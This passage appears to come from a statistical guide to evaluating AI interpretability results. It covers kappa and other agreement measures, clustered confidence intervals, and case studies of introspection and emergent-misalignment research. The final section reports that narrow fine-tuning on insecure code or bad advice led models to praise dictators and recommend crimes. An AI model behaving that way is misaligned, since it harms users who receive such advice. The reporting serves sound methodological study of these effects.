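Some of the 73% agreement would be expected by chance. If Jev had picked the best explanation at random each time, the two picks would have matched for about 48% of the features, because 43 features had two explanations, five had three and one had four. Agreement was 26 points above chance, out of a possible 52, which gives a *chance-corrected* agreement of 0.49, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chance level is a known constant here, so the ends of the Wilson interval convert in the same way, to 0.23 and 0.69.

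Usually the chance level isn't known, because scorers don't choose each label equally often. *Cohen's kappa* estimates it from the data. Suppose that two scorers each decide whether 50 explanations fit their neurons:

| | Scorer B: yes | Scorer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer A: yes** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **Scorer A: no** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%, with a Wilson interval of 71% to 92%. Each of them says yes 88% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the items and both would say no to 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. The expected agreement is the sum, 78.9%. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the expected agreement, kappa is

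**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

which here is (0.840 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.24. In counts, chance accounts for 39.4 of the agreements, and the scorers managed 2.6 of the 10.6 that remained.

A common guide from 1977 calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the guide's creators admitted the boundaries were arbitrary.

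### Why kappa depends on the mix of labels

Two scorers that are each right 90% of the time, on true and false explanations alike, and whose mistakes are independent will agree on 82% of items, whatever share of the explanations is true. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the explanations are true, 0.39 if 90% are, and 0.25 if 95% are. Kappa falls even though the scorers are equally accurate in all three cases, because two scorers who answer yes to nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. The evidence that they can recognise a bad explanation then has to come from the few remaining items.

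In the table, kappa for that case depends on the two items where both said no. If both had said yes to those, raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would be −0.09. If both had said no to two more of the items they agreed on, kappa would be 0.40.

Interpretability tests are often unbalanced on purpose. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a scoring set of 14 windows of text per feature, ten of which are random. If the feature is inactive in the random windows, a scorer that never predicts an activation would be correct on about ten of the 14. Two such scorers would agree perfectly, but their kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports kappa as 0 by convention in such cases.

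When the labels are more evenly mixed, kappa and raw agreement lead to similar conclusions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether explanations of 40 autoencoder features were plausible. They agreed on 37, or 92.5%, and kappa was 0.83.

Raw agreement and kappa can also differ for reasons other than chance agreement, such as being calculated on different items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language models with human judges and warn that 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. But their raw agreement leaves out the items that people called ties, and their kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so much of the gap probably comes from the ties. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact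 balanced labels lower it.

### What the alternatives change

Statisticians have proposed many replacements for kappa, and most of them differ only in p_e. The last column of this table shows what each would give for two scorers that independently answered yes to a random 88% of the items.

| Measure | Expected agreement | The 50 items | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | not used | 0.84 | 0.79 |
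| Cohen's kappa | from each scorer's own label rates | 0.24 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | from the pooled label rates | 0.24 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as for pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| G-index, or PABAK | always one half | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled rate of yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bangdiwala's B | a ratio of squared counts instead | 0.81 | 0.76 |

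The argument against kappa is that its formula for p_e gives a probability of agreement only if the two sets of answers are independent, which they won't be if the scorers are any good (AgreeStat, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*). Scorers may agree by luck on some items, but surely not on 79% of them. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several measures on 14 invented tables. On one with 85% agreement, kappa was 0.32 and AC1 was 0.81. They recommend Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates.

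This is an odd reason to prefer a measure, since anyone who wants a number close to raw agreement can report raw agreement. The last column seems like a more serious problem, because scorers that never looked at the items still had an AC1 of 0.73. A high AC1 therefore can't show that scorers tell good explanations from bad ones. Kappa does measure this, although very imprecisely when one label is rare.

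One measure of agreement can even rise while another falls. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used four language models to find certain loan conditions in 15,600 company reports, and then changed which documents counted. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models. Raw disagreement hardly changed, but positive answers became more common, which pushes the two coefficients in opposite directions.

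A paper can avoid most of this argument by printing the four counts, from which a reader can compute every measure above. It can also report two percentages that are easy to understand, positive and negative agreement. *Positive agreement* is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the two scorers' total yeses, here 80/88 = 91%. *Negative agreement* is the same calculation for noes, here 4/12 = 33%. These percentages show that the two scorers agree about good explanations and mostly disagree about bad ones, which neither 84% nor 0.24 makes clear.

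### An interval for kappa

The Wilson formula doesn't work for kappa, because p_e is also an estimate and changes from sample to sample. The usual approach is a bootstrap, which draws 50 items with replacement, keeping both scorers' answers to each item together, and computes kappa from the new table, including a new p_e. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the kappa values is the confidence interval.

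For the 50 items, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62, or from worse than chance to "substantial" agreement. About 13% of the resamples contain neither of the two items that both scorers rejected, and kappa can't be positive in those. A paper that reported "κ = 0.24, fair agreement" would claim far more than 50 items can support.

Each card must hold one independently sampled unit. Suppose that the 50 rows were five snippets for each of ten neurons. A vague explanation could make the scorers disagree on all five of a neuron's snippets, so each card should hold all the rows for one neuron. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes this version, the cluster bootstrap, which draws clusters with replacement, keeps every observation in each one drawn, and recomputes kappa. Chen's comparison also treats each neuron as a unit. Jev answered about 280,000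 questions about single tokens, but the standard error of its lead over GPT-4 is calculated from 400 differences, one per neuron.

In *C2R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about 30 autoencoder features, and a language model matched them 97.3% of the time. Treating one person's 450 predictions as independent gives an interval of 95.4% to 98.5%. But there were only about 12 mismatches per 450 predictions, and the paper doesn't report how they were spread across features. If all 12 came from one feature, 36% of bootstrap samples of the features would leave it out and show perfect agreement. We would then conclude that the model matches people on most features but fails badly on an occasional one.

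Resampling does not fully make up for having few neurons. In simulations with 20 people who each supplied several texts, Anglin found that intervals from one version of the cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91.7% of the time instead of 95%. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that the usual bootstrap for Krippendorff's alpha does much worse when agreement is high, because it holds part of the formula fixed instead of recomputing it.

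### Agreement is not accuracy

Two scorers that ignored the explanation and just counted marks on Neuronpedia's items would agree almost perfectly and be correct about 97% of the time.

Gun explains why agreement can't reveal an error that all the scorers share. It treats each scorer's output as the sum of the true value, the shared error and an individual error. Subtracting one scorer's output from another's cancels the true value and the shared error, leaving only the individual errors. Kappa and AC1 therefore can't recover the true value or the shared error, however large the sample.

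Gun had to go back to the documents to find the errors that the models shared. Two other language models read 220 of the reports in which all four original models had found no relevant condition, and 16 did contain one. All 16 misses came from rules that the original models shared, such as how the software selected the passages they read. Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong (interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

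Two scorers can make the same errors even when they are different models. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used two language models to grade answers to riddles. Each agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with kappas near 0.8, but the two models had about two-thirds of their errors in common. People disagreed on 27% of the answers that the models graded differently, more than eight times the rate for the other answers. Sending the models' disagreements to a human is therefore a sensible way to find hard cases, but it won't catch the mistakes that both models make.

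A scorer's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a test, but it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time.

Human explanations aren't a fully reliable standard for scoring either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the parts of six published circuits and compared its explanations with the published ones. The underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the circuits, so some of the agreement may have come from recall rather than the agent's experiments. Some of the disagreement arguably came from errors in the published explanations. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", but the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples.

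Researchers can sometimes test whether scorers use a shortcut by removing it. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that negatives carried the same pattern of marks as positives. The mark-counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. The score of a local copy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, changed by only −0.001 (interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it apparently never depended on the marks. Measuring how often the model agreed with another scorer could not have shown this.

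## Concept injection at ten token positions: when trials are not independent

Researchers can avoid scoring problems by designing a task whose answers need no interpretation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) disturbed a model's activations at one word as it read a list of ten, then asked it which word that was. Every trial had a known right answer, so the study could run millions of them without a judge. But those trials reuse the same few prompts, concepts and positions, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent trials would.

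### The task and the results

Each prompt lists ten words, labelled TOKEN 0 to TOKEN 9, and includes a warning that a researcher may have added a concept to the model's internal state at one of them. The model must give the label of that position or answer "none". The researchers computed the *concept vector* for a word by taking the model's activation at the end of "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for a large English vocabulary. They added this vector to the activation at one of the ten positions, at a layer and strength chosen on separate calibration data. The prompt text stays the same, so only the injection can change the answer. The answer is whichever of the eleven allowed responses scores highest as the model's first output, which involves no randomness.

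The test used every combination of 100 concepts, 30 prompts and 10 positions, for a total of 30,000 trials. The researchers repeated it in six *label settings*: digits, letters or number words, each in the usual order or shuffled. That makes 180,000 trials for each of three models.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right position after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
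| Answered "none" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Answered "none" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. With ordered digits as labels, injecting a random direction of the same size gave accuracies of 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% for the three models, so a disturbance alone isn't enough for them to identify the position.

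To choose the 100 concepts, the researchers screened each model's vocabulary and took 100 of the 300 words it located best on the calibration prompts. For comparison, they also took 100 words from the bottom of the second screening round. With ordered digits, Qwen located only 1.7% of those, against 48% of the well-located words. The results therefore describe concepts that a model locates well, and no interval can extend them to concepts in general.

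The study mainly aimed to find the components responsible for the models' answers. It identifies two groups of *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. Replacing the outputs of Qwen's gate heads with those from a run without an injection raised its share of "none" answers from 38% to 82%, even though the injection was still there.

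A further experiment separated the two roles. The researchers started from a run without an injection, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. If the router heads determine which position the model names, it should name the second one. Ten positions give 90 ordered pairs of different positions, so this experiment had 100 × 30 × 90 × 6 = 1.62 million trials per model.

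### From 1.62 million trials to about 340

For each rate in this experiment, the study reports a Wilson interval, which assumes 1.62 million independent trials, and a bootstrap interval. The bootstrap resamples the ten positions used for the gate heads and keeps all the trials from each sampled position. The last two columns here are calculated from the widths of the two intervals.

| Model | Position named | Rate | Wilson interval | Position bootstrap | Design effect | Effective sample size |
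|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | router heads' | 38.0% | 37.9% to 38.1% | 32.3% to 42.6% | 4,700 | 340 |
| Qwen | gate heads' | 2.9% | 2.9% to 2.9% | 2.2% to 3.7% | 840 | 1,900 |
| LLaMA | router heads' | 37.8% | 37.7% to 37.9% | 35.4% to 39.4% | 720 | 2,300 |
| LLaMA | gate heads' | 3.2% | 3.2% to 3.2% | 1.5% to 5.8% | 6,300 | 260 |
| Gemma | router heads' | 40.1% | 40.0% to 40.1% | 31.0% to 47.4% | 11,800 | 140 |
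| Gemma | gate heads' | 4.9% | 4.9% to 5.0% | 1.2% to 10.3% | 18,700 | 90 |

In the first row, the standard error for independent trials is √(0.38 × 0.62/1,620,000), or 0.038 percentage points. The bootstrap interval is 10.3 points wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the bootstrap standard error is about 2.63 points, 69 times as large. Variance is the square of the standard error, so resampling positions multiplies the variance by 69², or about 4,700. This factor is the *design effect*. Dividing 1.62 million by it gives an *effective sample size* of about 340, the number of independent trials that would be equally precise.

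The narrow Wilson interval doesn't describe how much the rate would vary in any realistic rerun. Reusing the same prompts, concepts and positions would produce identical answers and a rate of exactly 38.0% again, while using new ones would probably change the rate by far more than 0.1 points. The interval is right only for an experiment in which each of the 1.62 million trials has its own prompt, concept and pair of positions.

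Neither interval accounts for how the rate changes with different labels, a limitation the study notes for the Wilson intervals. Qwen named the router heads' position in 27% of trials with shuffled digits and 50% with ordered number words. Gemma's rates ranged from 15% to 63%. The 38.0% is an average over six particular tasks, and the rate on a seventh could fall well outside either interval.

The conclusion about the two kinds of head still holds despite all this. Qwen named the router heads' position 13 times as often as the gate heads', and the router heads' position was ahead in all 18 combinations of model and label setting.

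A related result is less secure. The researchers injected a concept at one position and forced the router heads to attend to another. The study describes the forced position as the most frequent answer in all three models. Averaged over the label settings, Gemma named the forced position in 36.0% of trials, answered "none" in 30.8% and named the injected position in 27.6%. The Wilson margins of about 0.1 points make this order look more certain than it is. The position bootstrap gives 30.0% to 40.8% for the forced position and 25.0% to 38.0% for "none". If those two rates varied independently, their difference of 5 points would have a margin of more than 8. The true margin is probably larger, because a position where the model often says "none" leaves fewer trials for the other answers. With ordered digits, Gemma named the injected position more often than the forced one, 47% against 36%.

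### How a correlation becomes a design effect

A group of related trials is a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike two trials from the same cluster are. Anglin defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

If ρ is 0, one trial in a cluster provides no information about the others beyond the overall rate. If ρ is 1, all the trials in a cluster have the same result.

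To get the design effect, suppose there are k independent clusters of m trials each, so that n = km. A single right-or-wrong trial with true rate p has variance p(1 − p), and two trials from one cluster have covariance ρp(1 − p). The number of successes in one cluster is a sum of m trials. Its variance contains m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

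Adding k independent clusters multiplies this by k. Turning the total into a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves

**variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].**

The first part is the textbook formula, so the bracket is the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the bracket.

In the first row of the table, each of the ten positions has 162,000 trials, so an intraclass correlation of only about 0.03 is enough to produce a design effect of 4,700. At that correlation, the rates at different positions have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the rate might be 30% at one position and 46% at another. Such a small correlation would hardly matter with five trials per position, but with 162,000, nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only ten positions.

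Another ten million trials at the same ten positions would not narrow the position interval. The effective sample size approaches k/ρ as m grows, and the experiment has already reached that limit, which for Qwen is 10/0.029, or about 340.

The run without an injection is the opposite extreme because its answers depend only on the prompt. Filling in all 30,000 rows would copy each prompt's answer 1,000 times, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 1 = 1,000, and the effective sample size is 30,000 / 1,000 = 30. The introspection study uses this sample size for each label setting.

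Over the six settings, Qwen wrongly reported a position in 19 of 180 such runs, or 10.6%. The Wilson interval is 6.9% to 15.9%, whereas treating the data as 180,000 trials would give 10.4% to 10.7%. Even the 180 runs may not be independent, because the same 30 lists of words appear under all six kinds of label. If a list always produced the same answer whatever its labels, there would be only 30 independent cases, and the interval would be about 4% to 26%. The number of false reports varied from one to eight across the settings, so the effective number of independent cases is somewhere between 30 and 180.

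### Three ways to compute an interval

The probe experiment described at the start had 20 prompts with ten positions each, and the probe was right in 150 of 200 trials. The spread of its results gives an estimated ρ of 0.39. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate ρ precisely, so a cautious researcher might use 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 200 trials carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens from about 69–81% to about 59–86%.

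This is one of three common procedures, the *Wilson interval at the effective sample size*:

1. Estimate ρ from the data, or assume a value.
2. Divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective size. If the clusters are unequal, use their average size for m.
3. Put the effective size into the Wilson formula in place of n, and the observed rate times the effective size in place of the number of successes.

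The *clustered standard error* needs no separate estimate of ρ. Let s be the score of a trial, 0 or 1, and s̄ the overall average. In a form equivalent to Miller's, the formula is

**SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄) ]² ).**

The formula sums the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. A cluster contributes little when the deviations of its successes and failures cancel before the squaring, and much more when its trials all deviate in the same direction.

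In the probe experiment, the ten prompts with perfect scores have totals of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The five prompts with seven right have totals of −0.5, and the five with three right have −4.5. The squares add up to 62.5 + 1.25 + 101.25 = 165, so the standard error is √165/200, or 6.4 points. (The spread of the prompt averages gave 6.6 because that calculation divides by 19 instead of 20.)

The *cluster bootstrap* works here as it does for kappa. Each resample draws 20 prompts, with all ten trials from each, and gives a new rate. The *hierarchical bootstrap* also resamples the trials within each prompt, which makes the interval wider.

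| Method | Interval for 150 of 200 |
|---|---|
| Wilson, 200 independent trials | 69% to 81% |
| Clustered standard error, plus or minus 1.96 | 62% to 88% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 62% to 87% |
| Wilson at the effective size, ρ = 0.39 | 61% to 85% |
| Wilson at the effective size, ρ = 0.5 | 59% to 86% |

The methods that allow for clustering give similar answers here, so using one of them matters much more than which one. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy on about 30 texts from each person and an intraclass correlation near 0.1. Intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, hierarchical bootstrap intervals contained it 94.7% of the time, after one invented person with one success and one failure was added to the data. Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals did about as well when they used the effective sample size and were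 corrected for the small number of people. That correction matters most when there are very few clusters. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap intervals were wider than necessary, and the cluster bootstrap was a better choice.

When every trial succeeds, the clustered standard error is zero and the ordinary cluster bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. If the probe had been right in all 200 trials, every deviation would be zero, so the data would contain no information about ρ and the researcher would have to assume a value. The lower limit of the Wilson interval would be 90% with ρ = 0.5 and 84% with ρ = 1, compared with 98% if the trials were treated as independent.

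A researcher can also use the design effect to plan an experiment. For 400 texts with 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with 50 texts per person. The second margin is wider because that design has only eight people. In the probe experiment with ρ = 0.5, adding 20 more prompts to the original 20 would double the effective size of 36. Reading 1,000 positions in each of the original prompts would raise it only to 40.

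A difference between two conditions can still be detectable in clustered data when both conditions share the same clusters. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured how often language models mention certain brands, using 50 prompts with 15 runs each. For leading brands, GPT-5.4's rate was 3.8% (interval 3.0% to 4.7%) and GPT-5.5's was 4.4% (3.5% to 5.3%). These intervals overlap heavily, but both models answered the same prompts, so the comparison is paired. The difference was 0.59 percentage points, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.94, which excludes zero. A comparison of Gemma's forced position with "none" should likewise compute the difference within each resample.

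### Is the position bootstrap conservative?

The introspection study describes its position intervals as "deliberately conservative", meaning that they should be at least wide enough. They are wider than the Wilson intervals, but whether they are wide enough depends on which parts of the experiment would be new if it were repeated.

A good argument for the study's description is that the task has exactly ten positions and the researchers used all of them. If the claim is about this task, the ten positions are the whole population. Differences between them then add no uncertainty to the average, just as differences between the six label settings add none to an average over those six. An interval that treats the positions as a random sample includes variation that a rerun of the same task wouldn't have.

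In a simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly from a population instead of first drawing people and then taking their texts. The ordinary intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time, even though texts by the same person were alike. Related trials make the textbook interval too narrow when the clusters themselves are a sample and a different sample of clusters could have given a different answer.

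The prompts and the concepts are samples in this sense, and the position bootstrap holds both fixed. Every position has the same 30 prompts and 100 concepts. If those prompts happened to be easy, the rates at all ten positions would be too high, and the spread among the positions wouldn't reflect this error. The study resamples concepts in a separate bootstrap analysis of why the model locates some concepts better than others, but neither bootstrap resamples the prompts, which seem the most natural unit for a claim about how the model responds to this kind of task.

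The bootstrap also leaves out part of the variation between positions. Each trial has one position for the gate heads and another for the router heads, and the researchers resampled only the gate positions. Each gate position is paired with the nine other positions for the router heads, so all ten clusters average over nearly the same set of router positions. If the rate depended only on the router position, with a standard deviation of 8 points, resampling gate positions would give a margin of about 0.5 points, while resampling router positions would give about 5. Such variation seems quite likely, because the rate is how often the model names the router heads' position.

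Finally, a bootstrap with only ten clusters tends to be too narrow, even for the variation that it does include.

So "conservative" is plausible for a claim about these ten positions, these prompts and these concepts, but for new prompts it is an assumption the study doesn't test.

### Resampling several factors at once

In the probe experiment, positions are *nested* within prompts, because each position belongs to one prompt. The introspection experiment is *crossed*, because every concept appears in every prompt at every position, so each trial belongs to a prompt cluster, a concept cluster and a position cluster. Clustering by only one of these still treats trials in different clusters as independent, even when they share one of the other two.

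The bootstrap extends to this case. Each resample consists of 30 prompts and 100 concepts, drawn separately with replacement. It includes every trial whose prompt and concept were both drawn, counted once for each combination, so if one prompt came up twice and one concept three times, their shared trials count six times. The rate is computed for each of several thousand resamples. If the positions are also a sample, they are drawn separately too, but if they are a fixed set, all ten are kept. With two factors, the method overstates the noise in single trials about threefold, but that noise is negligible in a grid of this size.

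A formula shows roughly what such a bootstrap would find. In a large grid, the contributions of the factors add up:

**variance of the rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (ρ for prompts/30 + ρ for concepts/100 + ρ for positions/10).**

Here each ρ is the correlation between two trials that share only that factor. The last term disappears if the positions are fixed. The study doesn't report ρ for prompts or concepts, so the values in this table are guesses, applied to Qwen's 38.0%.

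| Assumed ρ for prompts | Assumed ρ for concepts | Margin, positions fixed | Margin, positions sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |

The position bootstrap's margin is about 5.2 points. That margin is conservative if the positions are fixed and prompts and concepts matter as little as positions apparently do. It stops being conservative once ρ for prompts passes about 0.08. In the probe experiment ρ was five times that, but that example was invented and is no guide to the real value. The researchers could use the answers they already have to check whether the margin is conservative.

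Resampling one factor while fixing another is sometimes the right choice. Jack and colleagues resample their 50 prompts and keep the set of brands fixed, which is appropriate for a claim about those brands but not for a claim about all the brands in a market.

### How much clustering matters in other studies

The effect of clustering varies widely between studies, and cluster size explains much of the variation. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of language models. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was about three times as large.

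Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a much smaller effect of clustering. They tested whether a model that checks mathematical solutions becomes more lenient after an exchange in which it checked and repaired a different solution. They had 465 solutions to check but only 50 such exchanges, so each exchange preceded about nine solutions. Clustering by exchange widened the intervals for the main result by a median of 14%. Across all their comparisons the median was 7%, and about a quarter of the intervals became narrower. Such narrowing can happen by chance when the true correlation within exchanges is close to zero.

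They also write that clustering puts the effective sample size "nearer 50 than 465" for the part of the variation due to the exchanges. The overall effective sample size was still about 360, because an interval 14% wider corresponds to a design effect of 1.3. It would have been only 50 if all the solutions that shared an exchange had given the same result. The adjustment was still worth making, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would be small, and in a simulation of their design the clustered intervals covered the true value 94% of the time.

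In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four models play strategic games. They ran each model 20 times in each of 160 conditions, which combined a game, an opponent's level of sophistication and the kind of information available about that opponent. Resampling whole conditions made the intervals for the four models' accuracy a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's, and the interval for all the models together 7.6 times as wide. The larger figure seems to come from having more trials in each condition, since pooling the models raised that number from 20 to 80. For that increase alone, the formula predicts an interval about eight times as wide as Wilson's. Zhang and Sarkar instead attribute the larger figure to the pooled data covering more conditions, but all four models faced the same conditions.

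The last column of this table gives the approximate ρ that each widening implies.

| Study | Cluster | Trials per cluster | Clustered width / ordinary width | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, RACE-H | passage | 3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Mazaheri and Mazaheri | earlier exchange | 9 | 1.14 | 0.04 |
| Miller, MGSM | question | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| Miller, DROP | passage | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| Zhang and Sarkar, one model | condition | 20 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
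| Zhang and Sarkar, all models | condition | 80 | 7.6 | 0.72 |
| Introspection study, Qwen's 38.0% | gate heads' position | 162,000 | 69 | 0.03 |

The smallest correlation goes with by far the largest widening of the interval. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's exchanges and the introspection study's positions have almost the same ρ, but clustering makes the interval 14% wider for the exchanges and 69 times as wide for the positions. A researcher therefore can't ignore clustering just because trials in the same cluster look only slightly alike. When an experiment generates thousands of trials from each prompt or position, a correlation too weak to notice can account for nearly all the uncertainty.

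The values for Zhang and Sarkar are high largely because the researchers designed some conditions to be much harder than others, which makes trials from the same condition alike. Some models chose the right move in over 90% of trials in one game when they had a description of the opponent, and in under 3% in another game when they had only a record of its past moves. If the claim is about average accuracy over this particular grid, the conditions are as fixed as the ten positions, and resampling them overstates the uncertainty. If the claim is about strategic games in general, the relevant sample is the four games, and treating the 160 conditions built from them as independent probably still overstates the sample size.

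## Thousands of answers to a few questions: the persona subspace study

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times and get different answers. This makes it easy to collect thousands of trials. In July 2026 the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf released *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which draws on 93,010 judged answers. Its statistical appendix counts prompts instead of answers, and the result of one comparison depends on that choice.

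### A narrow lesson that spreads

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a trained model for a task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Nadaf investigated why fine-tuning on a narrow topic makes a model misaligned more broadly. The study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same texts twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The main directions of difference between the two sets of activations form the *persona subspace*. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing those directions from its activations, 0.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary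 fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the main persona direction to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to 45.4%.

A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, and wasn't on the subject of the training data. (Removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving bad financial advice, so the study can't tell whether it removed misalignment or the ability to play a bad character.)

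### Counting the questions

| Experiment | Judged answers | Distinct prompts | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fine-tunes, 13 model versions | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
| Removing the subspace, three training runs | 2,100 | 83 | 150 for eight, 12 for the rest |
| Mixtures of bad data, each mixture | 670 | 52 | about 13 |

The eight prompts in the first row are the standard questions from Betley's study. The choice of questions matters, because Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on these eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Asking the eight questions another thousand times would have measured the 20% more precisely without bringing it closer to 6%.

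Nadaf writes that treating answers as independent narrows the interval without changing the estimate. That is true when every prompt has the same number of answers, but in the second row the numbers are very unequal. After ordinary fine-tuning, 484 of the 2,100 answers (23.0%) were misaligned, while the 27.7% is the average of the 83 prompts' own rates. These imply a rate of about 19% on the eight standard questions and 29% on the other 75 prompts. The standard questions lower the pooled rate because they supply 57% of the answers but only 10% of the prompts.

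Even 83 may overstate the number of different questions. The study's list of categories puts 32 of the other 75 prompts under the same eight standard questions, apparently as repeats and rewordings. If so, the experiment has about 51 different questions, and some of those are also closely related (13 involve a vulnerable user).

### Two mixtures of bad data

Nadaf also tested whether a fixed amount of bad training data does more harm when it covers more subjects, and concluded that it does, based on the probabilities that the models give to fixed misaligned answers. Among the judged answers, however, 26.9% were misaligned after training on bad data about code, medicine, finance and sports, compared with 41.0% after training on the same amount about code and finance alone.

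| Training data | Misaligned | Wilson interval, 670 answers | Wilson interval, 52 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data, four subjects | 26.9% | 23.6% to 30.3% | 16.7% to 40.2% |
| Bad data, code and finance | 41.0% | 37.4% to 44.8% | 28.7% to 54.6% |
| Harmless data, four subjects | 1.0% | 0.5% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 8.7% |

If the 670 answers were independent, the first two intervals would be clearly separated and the p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A reader would conclude that spreading the data over four subjects made the model much safer, the opposite of the study's claim. When the 52 prompts are treated as the independent units instead, the intervals overlap and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The difference between bad and harmless data is clear in both analyses.

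Nadaf concludes that the order of the first two rates can't support any claim. That is sensible, but the overlap doesn't prove it, because both models answered the same 52 prompts and the comparison should use the difference on each prompt. If the two models' results correlated above about 0.4 across prompts, the p-value would fall below 0.05 even with this conservative count. Nobody can check the correlation, because the software saved only the overall rate for each mixture. A file with the prompt and verdict for every answer would have made the check possible.

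The study also compares the four-subject rate with the average for models trained on one subject. That average, 15.4%, is just below the lower end of 16.7% for the four-subject rate's interval, although the study reports it as inside the interval. But the single-subject average has its own uncertainty, and the study's test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.15.

### When the prompt count is too cautious

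Answers to the same prompt vary, but using 52 as the sample size assumes that they all agree and that a second answer adds no information.

For the financial fine-tune, Nadaf did keep the individual verdicts and could resample the 83 prompts, which gave an interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for the 27.7%. A Wilson interval with a sample size of 83 would be 19.2% to 38.2%, over 40% wider. The spread between prompts implies that the 2,100 answers were equivalent to about 175 independent ones, so a sample size of 83 is too small by a factor of two and 2,100 is too large by a factor of twelve.

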